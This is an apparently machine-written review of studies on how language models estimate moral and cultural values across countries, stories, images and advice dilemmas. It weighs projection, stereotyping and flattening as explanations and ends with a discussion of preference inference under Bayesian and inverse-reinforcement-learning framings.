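Two further tests make it less likely that the result depends on English or on one questionnaire. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The pattern also appeared with a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, such as helping family and returning favours. That comparison covered 63 countries and 29 languages.

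### What kind of error this is

The researchers call these errors stereotyping. They have in mind the human habit of seeing more good qualities in groups like one's own than in outsiders. But stereotyping in the narrower sense of exaggerating how much a group differs from others would often produce errors in the opposite direction. Moroccans care more about purity than people in WEIRD countries do, so a model that underestimates how much they care about it makes them look more like Americans. In a university article by Sales (2025), Zewail described an early result similarly, saying that models "think everyone has the same level of endorsement for moral values".

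A model could predict values that are too similar across countries because of projection or ignorance. The results for purity fit projection better. Ignorance alone would make a model's estimates too low for some countries and too high for others, but these models' estimates were too low for most. A model would make this error if it gave purity little weight in its own answers and projected them onto other countries, or if it got its idea of a typical person from American books.

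Projection explains the models' errors about authority less well. If the models' own views resembled those of liberal Americans, projecting them would lower the models' estimates of how much people value authority. But the models overestimated how much people in Western countries value it. Guesses that drift toward a world average would produce this error if Western countries value authority less than most. The error about equality may reflect a stereotype rather than projection, since someone who thinks of equality as a Western ideal will underestimate how much people elsewhere value it, whatever their own view.

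Another possible explanation is favouritism towards certain countries, which doesn't depend on the model's own answers to the questionnaire. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) cites work by Kamruzzaman and Kim, who gave models a nationality and asked them to evaluate nations. The models favoured Western Europe over Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa. A model with this bias might attribute more of every virtue to Canadians, including some it doesn't rate highly itself. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need each model's own ratings of the same statements.

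The survey may also account for part of the pattern, if people in non-Western countries are more inclined to agree with statements whatever their content. The participants answered online and may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots. Such people are likely to be closer to Western opinion, which probably has the opposite effect on the purity results, so the models may be even further from the views of ordinary Moroccans than the figures suggest.

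### Four ways of bringing in a country

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, did record the models' own answers. They gave 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Egypt and Spanish for Mexico. Each question came in four framings:

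- **Language only:** the question in the local language, with no country named.
- **User's country:** the same question after a statement such as "I am from Egypt."
- **Role-play:** an instruction to answer as if from Egypt.
- **Forecast:** a request to predict how someone from Egypt would answer.

Asking a model to forecast the values of people in another country is a direct request for its reading of those values. Asking it to role-play is a less direct request for much the same thing. If the prompt only mentions the user's country, the model can still give its own view.

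Let B be the model's own answer in English with no country mentioned, R its answer under one of the framings, and H the spread of answers that people in the country gave. With d as a distance from 0 to 1, the study's measures are

baseline gap = d(B, H)

response gap = d(R, H)

shift = d(R, B)

alignment = baseline gap − response gap

For questions with ordered options, d is the Wasserstein distance. For other questions, it is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. A positive alignment means that the framing brought the model's answers closer to those of the people surveyed. This usually happened when the prompt mentioned their country.

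| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The forecast reduced GPT-5.4's gap from 0.343 to 0.270, but Claude's only from 0.312 to 0.293. Gemini's result is less certain than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable forecast for only 79.0% of questions, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4.

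The models' forecasts differed from their own answers by between 0.209 and 0.261 on average, so no model simply attributed its own view to everyone. This shift was larger than under any other framing, so a model's answer when it plays an Egyptian, or talks to one, is a poor guide to what it predicts about Egyptians.

Projection can't explain all of the gap between a model's forecast and a country's answers, because the researchers compared one answer from the model with the answers of a whole population. On the question about caring for parents, the best single answer for China is strong agreement. Nearly everyone there agreed, but over a third chose something other than strong agreement, so even that answer leaves a gap of about 0.10. German opinion is more divided, and the best single answer leaves a gap of at least 0.24. A model could therefore identify the middle of opinion in every country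 and still have a substantial gap.

The same problem makes small improvements hard to interpret. If a model switched from "agree" to the neutral option when asked about Germans, its answer would shift by 0.25 but its gap would shrink by only about 0.01. Claude's forecasts differed a lot from its own answers but were only slightly closer to the public's. This could mean that the forecasts were often wrong, or that many of the shifts were between answers about equally far from those of a divided public. Asking the model what percentage of people would choose each option would avoid this problem.

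The prompts may also have encouraged projection. Every prompt, including the forecast, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it wasn't sure. A model with little information about Jordan that followed this instruction would give its own view, even if it could have made a better guess.

The improvements were largest for countries whose values differ most visibly from those of the English-speaking world. Jordan's was the largest for three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large gains. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4's alignment improved by only 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025. Models that start out close to British opinion have less room to improve, but Qwen's forecasts for all three countries were further from the survey than its own answers were. Its forecasts were better than its own answers on about a quarter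 of the questions it answered and worse on about 40%. Projection can't produce this result, because it pulls a forecast toward the model's own answer but never makes it less accurate than that answer.

Models built for a particular language didn't predict its speakers better than the best general models. For Arabic, forecasts by the specialised model Jais had an average alignment of −0.022, compared with 0.114 for GPT-5.4. A Hindi model, Airavata, did about as well as Claude for India but much worse than GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

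### Distances between countries

Projection should also make countries look more alike. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) tested this on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. When models answered as a "typical person", their answers placed them among the Catholic countries of Europe. When the prompt named a country, their answers consistently fell short of its people's actual position on the map.

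Projection would produce this result if the models' own answers were also near Catholic Europe. But a model that answers as a typical person, as GPT did in its lists for "an average person", is already predicting someone else's values. Models may reuse that prediction for countries they know little about.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (2026), Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli measured distances between countries without naming any country to the model. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 13 actions, such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence, from never justifiable (1) to always justifiable (10). They asked in the languages that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had used for interviews in each country. The model gave its own ratings, so the experiment shows how it might answer a user in Urdu or Polish, not what it predicts Pakistanis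 or Poles believe.

The researchers calculated the distance between each pair of countries in the surveys and in the model's answers. WEIRD countries were closer to much of the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances among the WEIRD countries and among the others tended to be slightly larger, except between countries that share a language.

Shared languages probably explain some of this. Interviewers used English for 86% of the Kenyan survey and 81% of the Singaporean one, so the model's scores for those countries are mostly its English scores, which are also used for the United States. Kenya and the United States would therefore look similar however the model answered. The same applies to Spain and Latin America. Shared languages don't explain the results for Morocco or Indonesia, where people answered in languages that no Western country in the surveys used.

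Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, had models assign probabilities to pairs of sentences, one saying that people in a named country believe something is right and the other that they believe it is wrong. They compared the two probabilities to get a score, averaged it over five pairs of moral terms and two phrasings, and measured how much the scores varied between countries. On World Values Survey topics, the variance was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models.

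This is a large compression, but the models were very small and mostly old, such as GPT-2. Comparing the variances directly is also risky, because the size of a score built from probabilities depends on how researchers convert it to the survey's scale. It is safer to test whether the models' scores vary most on the topics that divide countries most. The results there were also poor, since none of the correlations between the two sets of variances was statistically significant.

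Larger models did better in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), by Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with survey answers at 0.50 for the World Values Survey and 0.62 for a Pew survey. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, despite its size, correlated negatively with both. The correlations reflect differences between topics as well as between countries. People everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce, so a model that predicts this can score well even if it can't predict how Nigeria differs from Sweden.

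### Flattening and caricature

Models that understate differences between countries often understate differences within them too. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that models asked to answer as someone with a given identity can misportray the group, for example by answering as outsiders imagine its members would, and also flatten it, showing less variety among its members than there is. They say that prompting models with identities can also encourage essentialism, the assumption that an identity determines what a person thinks.

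A model can flatten a country's people and exaggerate the country's difference from others at the same time. To measure the second error, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, calculate how far each country's answers are from the average of all the countries, using a version of the Jensen–Shannon measure. They then divide the models' result by the human one:

preservation = average difference between countries in the models' answers / average difference in people's answers

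A figure below 100% means that the models understate the differences between countries, and a figure above 100% means that they exaggerate them, which Chae and colleagues call caricature.

One study simulated 300 respondents for each of six countries, including Germany, India and Kenya, with four open-weight models. When the prompt gave only a respondent's country, preservation of the differences between countries on World Values Survey questions was between 184% and 461%. When it added a detailed profile of the person's beliefs, personality and way of life, preservation fell to between 14% and 28%. The profiles used the same list of traits for every country, which probably removed some real differences before the models answered.

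The high figures could arise without the models exaggerating national averages, if their answers vary too little within each country. Suppose every simulated German agrees that adult children must care for their parents, and every simulated Indian strongly agrees. The two averages are only one step apart, but the Jensen–Shannon measure ignores the order of the options and treats the countries as completely different. This seems a likely explanation for part of the result, since *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* also found that models' answers for a country are much more concentrated than people's.

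Flattening can also improve a model's apparent accuracy. The detailed profiles produced the smallest differences between countries, but by standard measures they usually came closest to each country's survey answers. If countries differ less from one another than the models differ from all of them, giving every country nearly the same moderate answers can score better than trying to tell them apart. A model can therefore fit well on average even if it has lost most of the difference between Kenya and Germany.

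Chuyao Wang used small Qwen and Llama models to simulate people from the European Social Survey in 30 countries, using 42 questions. Given only a person's gender, age and birth year, the models produced country averages that had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve it. The models could barely predict how individuals within a country differed.

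Chuyao Wang concludes that a model predicts nearly the same values for everyone in a country, however the person is described. Those predictions could reflect what people there believe or only what others say about them, and a correct national average doesn't show which. The predictions also weren't very accurate. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, estimated national averages better than any version of the simulation and ranked countries about as well.

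Some of the worst errors came from unclear prompts rather than from culture. On certain questions, the models ranked countries almost backwards because the prompt gave a numerical scale without labels for its ends. Adding labels fixed this. A researcher who left out the labels might have concluded that the model mistook liberal countries for conservative ones.

### Which topics show a pull and which show exaggeration

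Models' predictions seem most likely to be pulled toward their own answers on purity, followed by sexual and family morality. Exaggerated differences are more scattered across topics, and the errors on several topics fit neither pattern.

On religion, current models seem to read people fairly well. Wedgwood and colleagues scored answers on this topic from 0 (secular) to 1 (religious), and forecasting brought GPT-5.4 closer to the human averages by 0.384. It placed the Arab countries well above the world average, and China, Canada and Britain well below, as the survey does. This limits how much GPT-5.4 can be projecting. If D is the distance between its own answers and the human averages, projection with weight w leaves an error of wD, so the improvement is

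(1 − w)D = 0.384

D can't be more than 1, so w can't be more than about 0.62. The actual value of w is probably much lower, because D would be 1 only if the model and the people were at opposite ends of the scale on every question. Models may still underestimate how much people care about purity, since caring about purity isn't the same as being religious. The models that Zewail and colleagues tested were also mostly older.

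GPT-4o-mini's answers in every language stayed close to the range of opinion in WEIRD countries on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. People in those countries are more accepting of these things, so the model's answers should be more permissive than opinion elsewhere. Vicario and colleagues describe this error inconsistently and at one point call the model more restrictive than people outside the West. These topics account for most of the reduced distance between WEIRD and other countries.

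Models' estimates on the same topics are harder to interpret. In the first of the two studies led by Mohammadi, sex before marriage divided countries more than any other World Values Survey topic, with a variance of 0.219, but no model's estimates had a variance above 0.014. The models also overestimated most countries' acceptance of it. A general habit of favouring approving words explains this better than the projection of a liberal view, because these models overestimated acceptance across a list of topics that includes stealing and wife-beating. GPT-5.4's forecasts about gender don't lean consistently in one direction either. It overstated how egalitarian Argentina and Canada are compared with the rest of the world but understated this for Britain, whereas projecting support for equality would have raised all three forecasts.

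The results for dishonesty were different. GPT-4o-mini almost always condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare-dodging, in every language and more harshly than people do. Since many people in non-Western countries also condemn these acts strongly, the model's answers made countries look more alike without making them look more Western in particular. If a model projected these answers onto people, it would underestimate how many in any country tolerate a little tax cheating. Vicario and colleagues didn't ask the model to predict other people's views, so their experiment can't show whether it projects its own.

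Political violence is the main exception to compression. People in nearly every country reject it, but GPT-4o-mini's answers were generally more permissive and varied more across languages than people's answers do across countries. The phrase could mean a riot or an assassination, and the model may have interpreted it differently in different languages. Political violence also produced the largest average error in Mohammadi and colleagues' larger study, at 0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1, though much of that came from weak models. The death penalty, suicide and prostitution show no clear pattern. Vicario and colleagues found the model's answers more accepting of them than those of people outside the West, but they also found considerable overlap between Western and other countries.

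A model may make some of these errors because it applies what it knows about one kind of morality to another. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson, 2024) argues that GPT-4's estimates for a country are more accurate in some moral domains than in others. If a model uses a single ranking of countries, from most to least permissive, for every issue, it can be right about divorce and wrong about bribery, because a country that accepts divorce may not accept bribery.

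Most current models have difficulty predicting institutional trust. GPT-5.4 greatly exaggerated how far trust in India is above the world average, failed to predict the high trust that people in China reported, and placed several low-trust countries too close to the average. The last two errors make countries look too similar, but ignorance explains them as well as projection does.

GPT-5.4's forecasts about science were wrong in another way. It predicted that people in Argentina and Colombia would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. For Morocco it made the opposite mistake. A stereotype that religious people distrust science could explain the error about Morocco, but it would hardly explain why the model overestimated optimism in Colombia.

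## How models read values in stories, texts and personal dilemmas

A model that wrongly estimates the average German's values may still correctly interpret one German's letter, because the letter contains evidence about its writer that a survey question doesn't. Most interpretation outside research starts from this kind of text, such as a story, a comment or a request for advice. But no survey gives the correct reading of a single comment or person, so researchers testing models on these texts have to decide what to compare the models' readings with.

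### The morals of fourteen novels

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compared models with ordinary readers by asking both for the moral of a story. One story can support several morals. When Aesop's hardworking ant refuses to share its food with the grasshopper, one reader may conclude that hard work pays off and another that those who have plenty should share.

The researchers chose one novel from each of 14 countries, including Egypt, Korea, Brazil and Sweden, and machine-translated a Wikipedia plot summary of each into 14 languages, producing 196 passages. Three fluent speakers from the matching region wrote a one-sentence moral for each passage, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models read the same passages, with instructions to answer as a native speaker who had grown up in the country.

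Wu and Piper compared morals using software that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, with 1 for identical sentences. Morals from two people who read the same story in the same language scored 0.429 on average. GPT-4o's morals scored 0.472 against people's, and those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.473. Morals from the five smaller models scored between 0.340 and 0.403.

The two large models were therefore closer to people than people were to one another, but this doesn't mean they understood the stories better. Suppose the morals three readers draw from a story lie at 1, 5 and 9 on a line. The readers are 5.3 apart on average, while a model that answers 5 is on average 2.7 away from them. Wu and Piper think the large models similarly landed near the centre of what people say.

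Most of the models' morals also varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and in 7 of Gemini's. Two small models' morals varied more than people's but matched people's poorly, so the extra variety probably came from bad answers.

The morals that people drew from the stories differed very little by culture. People who read a story in different languages had a similarity score of about 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only about 0.01. This effect is just short of statistical significance in the paper's main text and well within it in the appendix, but it is tiny in both. Two Koreans disagreed about a story almost as much as a Korean and a Swede did. Most of the variety that the models lacked was therefore between individuals, not cultures. A model that correctly gave one typical moral for each country would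 still look too uniform on this test.

The effect may be small partly because three readers per passage can't reveal much about a culture. Wu and Piper also discarded about 12% of the human morals because they resembled AI output, and collected replacements. One discarded moral, "Letting go of the one you love can be the greatest act of love", ended the same way as GPT-4o's. People write platitudes too, so some of the discarded morals may have been genuine, and removing those would make people look more different from models. But the comparisons between people and models came out the same way when the researchers put the discarded morals back.

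The difference in instructions may matter more. Wu and Piper asked people for the story's central lesson, but told the models that the moral should reflect values "important and widely accepted in your culture". A model that follows this instruction will avoid unusual or contested lessons.

This could explain some of the results when the researchers sorted the morals by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. The models' morals favoured common values, such as security and benevolence, and less often reflected power, achievement and hedonism. Earlier surveys cited by Wu and Piper found that people in most countries rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, and that countries differ more in how far they endorse the unpopular values. The values that best distinguish countries therefore appeared least often in the models' morals.

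GPT-4o and Gemini did the sorting, though, and their results differed. GPT-4o classified 35.9% of the human-written morals as expressing none of the ten values, compared with 4.8% for Gemini. Both placed almost no model-written morals in that category. A moral like "Fate always finds you", which a Dutch reader wrote for the Korean novel, is hard to place in any list of values.

Nevertheless, in more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers from the same 14 backgrounds consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. When people had written both morals, readers slightly preferred the one from their own culture. Readers may have chosen GPT-4o's morals for their polish, so the preference isn't good evidence that GPT-4o understood the stories as local readers do. The study can't test for projection either, because the researchers never asked the models for a moral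 without specifying a country.

### Whose labels count as correct

Researchers also test models by asking which moral concerns a text expresses. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports the most favourable results. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 English tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, for which nearly 700 people had provided over 250,000 labels. The models had to classify whether each text expressed care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

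The human labellers often disagreed, so the researchers had no answer key. They used a statistical method that estimates both the correct labels and each labeller's reliability. It relies on a weak version of Davidson's assumption, that people are right more often than wrong. By these estimates, the models typically ranked among the top quarter of labellers. They missed 19.4% of the moral concerns on average, compared with 52.7% for people. They flagged a concern where there was none in 16.1% of cases, compared with 10.1% for people.

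Some of the human labellers' supposed misses are debatable. One comment asks whether the French president, Emmanuel Macron, should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little to support the uprisings of 2010–2012. No human labeller saw moral content in it, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority, explaining that the writer wanted to protect Algerians and thought they deserved better. An independent expert sided with the models in most such cases. Still, the writer may have cared mainly about French influence, and Claude's reading adds a concern for victims that the comment never states. This charitable reading may well be right, but nobody checked it with the writer.

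Skorski and Landowska took their texts mainly from English-speaking countries and knew little about the labellers. Their study therefore shows that models read English texts much as careful English-speaking readers do. Such agreement should be easiest when the writer, the labellers and most of the model's training text share a background.

Models did worse in a study that included other languages. Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese for *MFTCXplain* and had native speakers label them. They scored models with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Models including GPT-4o reached 0.836 at detecting hate speech but mostly stayed below 0.35 at identifying moral concerns.

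The task was also harder than Skorski and Landowska's. It had ten categories, because each concern had a positive and a negative version, such as care and harm. The labels for the tweet "No one should suffer just because they're different" included harm but not care. A model that answered "care" would have confused two categories despite interpreting the tweet correctly. Scores were low in English too, so they don't show that models fail only in other languages. The clearest difference between languages was in another task, where models had to pick out the words that justified a label. The weakest matches with people's choices were mainly in the less widely represented languages.

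Two people labelled each Portuguese tweet, and they agreed well after discussing their differences. The English, Italian and Persian tweets had only one labeller per language. When a model's labels differ from the Persian ones, the model may have misread Persian speakers, or the labeller may have made choices that other Persian speakers would also dispute. The second possibility is serious because Wu and Piper's readers differed so much within each language.

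In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale (2026) compared several ways of measuring moral concerns in Chinese text. Translating the text into English and using English tools often lost a lot of cultural information, and so did searching for words from a Chinese list. Language models were more reliable and needed fewer labelled examples, but Cheng and Hale still recommend human checks because even the best models may miss cultural nuances.

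*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) takes a more favourable view of translation. It checks translations with LaBSE, one of the tools that Wu and Piper used to score similarity. Such a check can confirm that a sentence has kept its general meaning, but it may not detect a change from "right" to "respectful", as in the example of *talu*. Moral words also seem to keep their meaning better in some languages than others. When Farid and colleagues translated an English list of moral words into five languages and back again, the average similarity to the originals ranged from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.81 for Hindi.

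All these studies score a model against other readers' labels, and none includes the writers' own accounts of what they valued. That is reasonable when the model has to predict how a community will take a comment. It is a weaker test of the charge of projection, which is about the writer, because a model that projects the same values onto a text as the labellers do will get a perfect score.

### Values attributed to people in pictures

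A picture gives much less evidence of a person's values than a text does, so any reading of those values has to rest mostly on assumptions. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, used images that show the same person in different settings, such as a church and a mosque, or a poor and a rich home. They asked models for the person's moral, ethical and political values and collected 4.8 million answers. They checked whether the models' rankings of groups matched those from the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey on purity, loyalty and authority, the three concerns on which the two surveys agreed.

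Alibaba's Qwen3.6's ranking of nationalities correlated fairly well with the MFQ-2 (0.73) but only weakly with the World Values Survey (0.18). No model did best in more than one of the three kinds of setting (nationality, religion and income).

All six of the main models got the relationship between income and respect for authority wrong. Poorer respondents to the World Values Survey support authority more, for instance by expressing confidence in the army and police, but the models attributed more respect for authority to people in richer settings. The correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.83. They rest on only three income levels, but the agreement between six different models makes chance unlikely. Perhaps the models associate wealth with having authority and treat this as respect for it.

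Projection alone can't produce this error, because it moves groups closer together without changing their order. Something else, such as a stereotype, must have reversed the order. The reversal also appeared, though more weakly on average, when the researchers replaced the image with a written description of the setting, so the models probably learned much of it from text.

Some models also seemed to give a person's appearance more weight than the setting. Google's Gemma 3 put pairs of income levels in the survey's order 85% of the time when the person was Black but 19% of the time when the person looked Middle Eastern. Guessing would give 50%. Three other models also did worse than guessing for Middle Eastern people. Howard and colleagues suggest that these models may attribute the values of faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever their circumstances.

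A newer model, Gemma 4, refused more than 90% of these requests. Howard and colleagues think refusing may be better, because even an accurate average for a group is a poor reason to attribute values to one person in a photograph.

### Advice on ten dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, wrote ten requests for advice in which users describe their own situations, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One closely resembles the case of the woman who turned down the job abroad. The user is the eldest child of ageing parents and has a chance to work in another country. The parents say they will be fine, but the user can see that they are struggling, and the community thinks the eldest has a duty to stay.

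The requests came from imaginary users in ten countries. For nine of them, each model received every dilemma in the local language, in the local language with the country named, and in English with the country named. For American users, the models received only a plain English version. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country, based on World Values Survey answers.

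On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was largest, at 1.85, for a newly married woman whose husband wants her to give up her career. For a user who wants to challenge a manager, the advice was 0.26 points less individualist than the survey score.

The table shows four of the countries. Adding the gap to the survey score recovers the average score of the advice.

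| Country | Survey score, averaged over the dilemmas | Gap | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | +1.85 | 3.90 |
| India | 2.22 | +0.82 | 3.04 |
| Germany | 3.51 | +0.68 | 4.19 |
| Japan | 4.11 | −0.43 | 3.68 |

Japan had the highest survey score of the ten countries and was the only one where the advice was less individualist than the survey. Simple projection can't explain these figures, because it would put the advice for Japan between the models' default advice and the Japanese survey score. The advice for Japan scored 3.7, which is lower than both. The default advice, given in plain English with no country named, was the most individualist, so it must have scored above 3.8, the average for all 840 answers. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

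The table also shows that the advice varied much less between countries than the gaps did. The gaps for Nigeria and Japan are 2.28 points apart, but the advice differed by only 0.22. Nearly all the rest comes from the survey scores. The advice for India was close to balanced, and it counts as individualist only because India's survey score is so low. Nigeria's gap may also be inflated because its local-language version was in English, so a third of the Nigerian requests apparently gave the model no sign that the user was Nigerian.

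### Problems with the survey scores

The Japanese result therefore depends heavily on whether the survey scores measure what they should, and most of them don't seem to. The table compares Jeripity Venkata's labels for the survey items with the items that have the same numbers in IHSN's catalogue.

| Item | Jeripity Venkata's label | Item in the catalogue | Dilemmas scored against it |
|---|---|---|---|
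| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree one's parents chose, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender | Confidence in universities | A wife's career |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | An arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | The eldest child's move abroad, reporting a relative |
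| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event |

The scores fit the catalogue's items. Japan has the maximum score of 5.00 on the item labelled "divorce", and in IHSN's data 80.6% of Japanese respondents thought greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. Mexico also has 5.00 on the item labelled "authority", and 54.1% of Mexican respondents had no confidence at all in their government. The study therefore seems to have compared advice about an eldest child's duty to ageing parents with opinions about male executives, although the survey also has a question about caring for parents.

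The scores also exaggerate differences between countries. Under the study's formula, a country scores 5.00 only if every respondent gives the most extreme answer. Applying the formula to IHSN's figures gives about 4.6 for Japan and 4.1 for Mexico.

Japan has the maximum survey score of 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so advice on those four cannot be more individualist than the survey. This makes a negative gap for Japan much more likely. Jeripity Venkata repeated the analysis without the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, and Japan's gap grew slightly, to −0.48. But two of the remaining seven dilemmas also had the maximum score. If the Japanese are less individualist about family than these items suggest, the models' advice could match their views or even be more individualist.

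The advice scores are also uncertain. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, so one judge's scores explain only about a third of the variation in the other's. Both judges are language models and may share the lean they are supposed to measure. Their instructions also named the user's country, so a judge that stereotypes Japanese people as collectivist might have seen more collectivism in the same advice when the user was Japanese.

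Even with good survey scores and human judges, a national average would be the wrong standard for several of the dilemmas, because the users say what they want. The newly married woman says she doesn't want to give up her career, and the student whose parents chose the degree hates it and has a different passion. A model that believes them may give individualist advice because it has read them correctly, however unusual they are in their country. The eldest child's dilemma is a better test, because this user never says which choice they prefer.

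A model's advice reflects both how it reads the user and what it endorses, and this study doesn't separate the two. Researchers could do so by asking the model what the eldest child values most before asking what the eldest child should do.

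## When value inference keeps the assumptions it began with

Value inference means estimating what people value from what they say, choose or do. It starts with an assumption about which answers are likely. Good evidence should gradually replace that assumption, but some kinds of evidence can't, no matter how much is collected.

Suppose an interpreter starts out 80% confident that the woman who stayed with her parents values her career but gave in to pressure, and 20% confident that she values duty to her family. The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the career account. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the odds by how much better one account predicts each new observation:

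new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if she values her career / chance of it if she values duty)

If the interpreter sees her cook for her parents every evening, and both accounts predict this equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. After a hundred such evenings, the interpreter is still 80% confident in the career account. They may feel that they know her much better, even though the evenings gave them no evidence about which account is right.

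Suppose her parents sincerely encourage her to go, nobody else knows about the offer, and she turns down another job. If her refusal is three times as likely on the duty account, the odds fall to 4 to 3. A second observation of the same strength makes them 4 to 9, which puts duty at 69%. An interpreter who had started at 80% for duty would now be at 97%, and after six such observations both interpreters would be above 99% for duty. So the starting assumption matters less as observations accumulate, if they can distinguish between the accounts. Each observation must be a separate test, though, and an interpreter who starts completely certain will stay certain whatever the evidence.

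The figure of three also depends on the interpreter's assumptions. Another interpreter might think that an upbringing like hers teaches daughters to obey even when nobody is watching. To them, her private refusal is just as likely on the career account, so the fraction is 1 again. An assumption about family pressure can therefore determine both the starting odds and what counts as evidence against them.

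### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't solve this problem. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers people's goals by observing what they do. They describe a person with a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's behaviour, π:

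p(R) = π

The computer observes only π, the person's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann make its task as easy as possible by assuming that it knows what the person would do in every situation. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

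Each row of this table, for example, fits everything the woman does.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To care for her parents | She chooses sensibly |
| A career abroad | She gives in to her upbringing, even in private |
| Nothing at all | She follows fixed habits |
| To neglect her parents | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

The last two rows are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Any account must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and the third row contains little else, so it is about as short as an account can be. The fourth row reverses both her wants in the first row and the way she acts on them, which adds almost nothing to the length.

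These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large they are. They conclude that interpreters need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply these. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

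### Charity as the missing assumption

Charity is one candidate for the missing assumption. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a version of it on simulated agents that moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some agents planned well, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to random mistakes. A neural network had to infer both how the agents planned and what they wanted. The researchers then acted on what the network inferred the agents wanted and measured how much of the possible reward this earned.

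When the network started from the assumption that the agents were nearly rational, it earned 86.4% of the possible reward on average. Without that assumption it earned 2.6%, yet it was better at predicting what agents would do. For a perfectly rational agent, it correctly predicted 72.4% of moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the network that started with the assumption. A language model that correctly predicts the woman's next decision may likewise be wrong about why she makes it.

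An interpreter can also go wrong by assuming too much rationality. A network that treated every agent as perfectly rational earned 87.3% when this was true, but only 8.5% when an otherwise rational agent sometimes made random mistakes. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an interpreter who allows for no mistakes would have to conclude that the student wanted to miss the deadline. One who allows for the wrong mistake, such as impatience, might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night.

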